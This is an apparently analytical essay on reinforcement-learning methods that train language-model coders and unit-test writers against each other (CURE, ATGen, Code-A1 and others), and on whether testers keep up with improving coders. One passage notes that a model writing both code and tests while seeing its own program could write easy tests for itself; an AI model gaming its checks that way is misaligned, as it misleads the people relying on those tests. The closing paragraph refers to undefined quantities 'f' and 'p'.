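A wrong test does less harm if a program only has to pass more tests than the other candidates. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) use this method in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*. Their system, CURE, trains one model to write both programs and tests. For each task, the model writes several of each, and CURE selects the program that passes the most tests.

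Let *u* be the share of generated tests that are correct, *a* the chance that a wrong program passes a correct test, and *b* the chance that it passes a wrong test. In their model, correct programs pass every correct test and fail every wrong one. With enough tests, a correct program almost certainly beats a wrong one if

*u(1 − a) − (1 − u)b > 0*

The first term is what a correct program gains from correct tests, and the second is what it loses on wrong ones. In one of their experiments, *a* was 36.5% and *b* was 9.1% after training. At those rates, only about 13% of the tests have to be correct for the gain to exceed the loss. If programs had to pass every test, a correct program would almost always be rejected with so many wrong tests.

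The theorem assumes that wrong programs pass tests independently at these average rates. A model that misunderstands the task may make the same mistake in the program and the test, which raises *b*. If *b* were 50%, about 44% of the tests would have to be correct. Adding more tests also doesn't help if every correct test misses a particular fault.

Training with CURE raised the share of correct tests by an average of 37.8 percentage points and the share of correct programs by 5.3. But a correct test can still miss most faults. Wrong programs still passed 36.5% of the correct tests (*a*), compared with 42.2% under a simpler reward given when all correct programs passed. This comparison shows that the reward matters, but not whether the tester kept up as the coder improved.

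The CURE team says that training needs no ground-truth code, but it does use ground-truth tests, and a program counts as correct if it passes them. If a generated test exposes a fault that these tests miss, the training procedure treats the generated test as wrong and gives it no positive reward. This discourages the tests that would catch the faults the ground-truth tests miss. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a review, notes that other adversarial methods also rely on reference programs or tests.

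### Does the tester keep up with the coder?

In *ATGen*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2025) trained a tester on increasingly difficult bugs. When the tester could already break a program, they sampled new programs from GPT-4o-mini until they found a faulty one that passed the tester's current test. After training, 36.99% of the tests from the 7-billion-parameter version were correct and exposed the fault in the target program, compared with 16.24% for an earlier method. The code generator never improved, so the bugs got harder only because the team selected harder ones.

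ATGen argues that predicting the right output takes about as much reasoning as writing the program, while CURE says that a useful test can be much easier to write. Both can be right, because the difficulty depends on the input. For a sorting program, the correct output for three numbers is easy to write down, but exposing a subtle fault may require an input whose correct output is much harder to work out.

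In *Code-A1*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a coder and a tester as separate models. The coder earned reward for passing tests, and the tester for writing valid tests that the coder failed. The tester could read the coder's program, which would be risky if one model did both jobs, because that model could write easy tests for itself. The researchers used a reference solution to correct any wrong expected outputs in the tests.

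At all three model sizes, coders trained this way did slightly better than coders trained on human-written tests. In one task, the coder had to find sets of three numbers that add up to zero. An early program passed the human-written tests but mishandled repeated triples. The tester learned to try lists such as −2, 1, 1, 1, 1, which exposed the fault.

The testers improved more at writing correct tests than at detecting mutants:

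| Model size | Test accuracy before and after | Mutation score before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 16.3% → 27.1% | 22.3% → 26.4% |
| 3 billion | 20.9% → 30.9% | 42.6% → 49.6% |
| 7 billion | 28.7% → 37.2% | 51.3% → 53.1% |

A single model trained to write both programs and tests, without seeing the programs when it wrote the tests, had higher mutation scores than Code-A1 at every model size. But its tests were less accurate, so Code-A1 scored higher on the team's combined measure.

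The most relevant experiment used the tester to choose between several programs from the same coder. With the 3-billion-parameter models, the trained tester raised the original coder's average score from 60.8% to 65.8%, a gain of 5.0 points. It raised the trained coder's score from 66.2% to 67.8%, a gain of only 1.7 points.

The trained coder had fewer failures to remove, but this explains only part of the difference, because the tester also removed a smaller share of them (5%, compared with about 13% for the original coder). The trained coder's mistakes may have been harder to detect. Training may also have made its programs more alike, leaving the tester fewer good alternatives to choose from.

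Training the tester added only 0.7 points for the original coder and 0.4 for the trained one. The Code-A1 team concludes that adversarial tests ensure checking scales with coding ability, but these gains are too small to show that.

Code-A1 also keeps a "Mistake Book" of tests that the coder has failed. Without it, the smallest coder's score on HumanEval+ fell from 72.7% to 69.7%, which supports the argument that exposed faults should become tests. But the Mistake Book drops a test once the coder passes it, so it doesn't accumulate tests like an ordinary suite, and the tester has to find a fault again if it returns.

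*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) improves a coding agent and a code reviewer together. Its coder solved 82.1% of the tasks in DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, compared with 75.0% for the best coder from a search with a fixed evaluator. These percentages would fit a set of 28 tasks, so the difference may be only two tasks. They also measure only the coder's performance, not whether the reviewer kept catching the same share of its mistakes as it improved.

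Even when both sides improve against each other, they may drift away from realistic bugs. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026) trains one model to insert bugs and another to fix them. The bugs became harder for an unchanging fixer, and the fixer got better at repairing bugs from an unchanging bug writer. But the fixer's performance on realistic bugs improved early and then declined, especially on bugs written by people. The tests could confirm that a change broke the program, but not that a programmer would make that mistake. The method counters this drift by using examples of real bugs in both models' training.

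None of these experiments directly measures whether testers keep catching the same share of mistakes as coders improve. A better experiment would save coders and testers at several stages of training, pair every coder with every tester, and use much stronger hidden tests to identify the wrong programs. The tester would have kept pace on those tasks if the latest version caught at least as large a share of the latest coder's mistakes as the first version did with the first coder. Repeating the comparison on harder tasks would show whether *f* also falls when *p* does.
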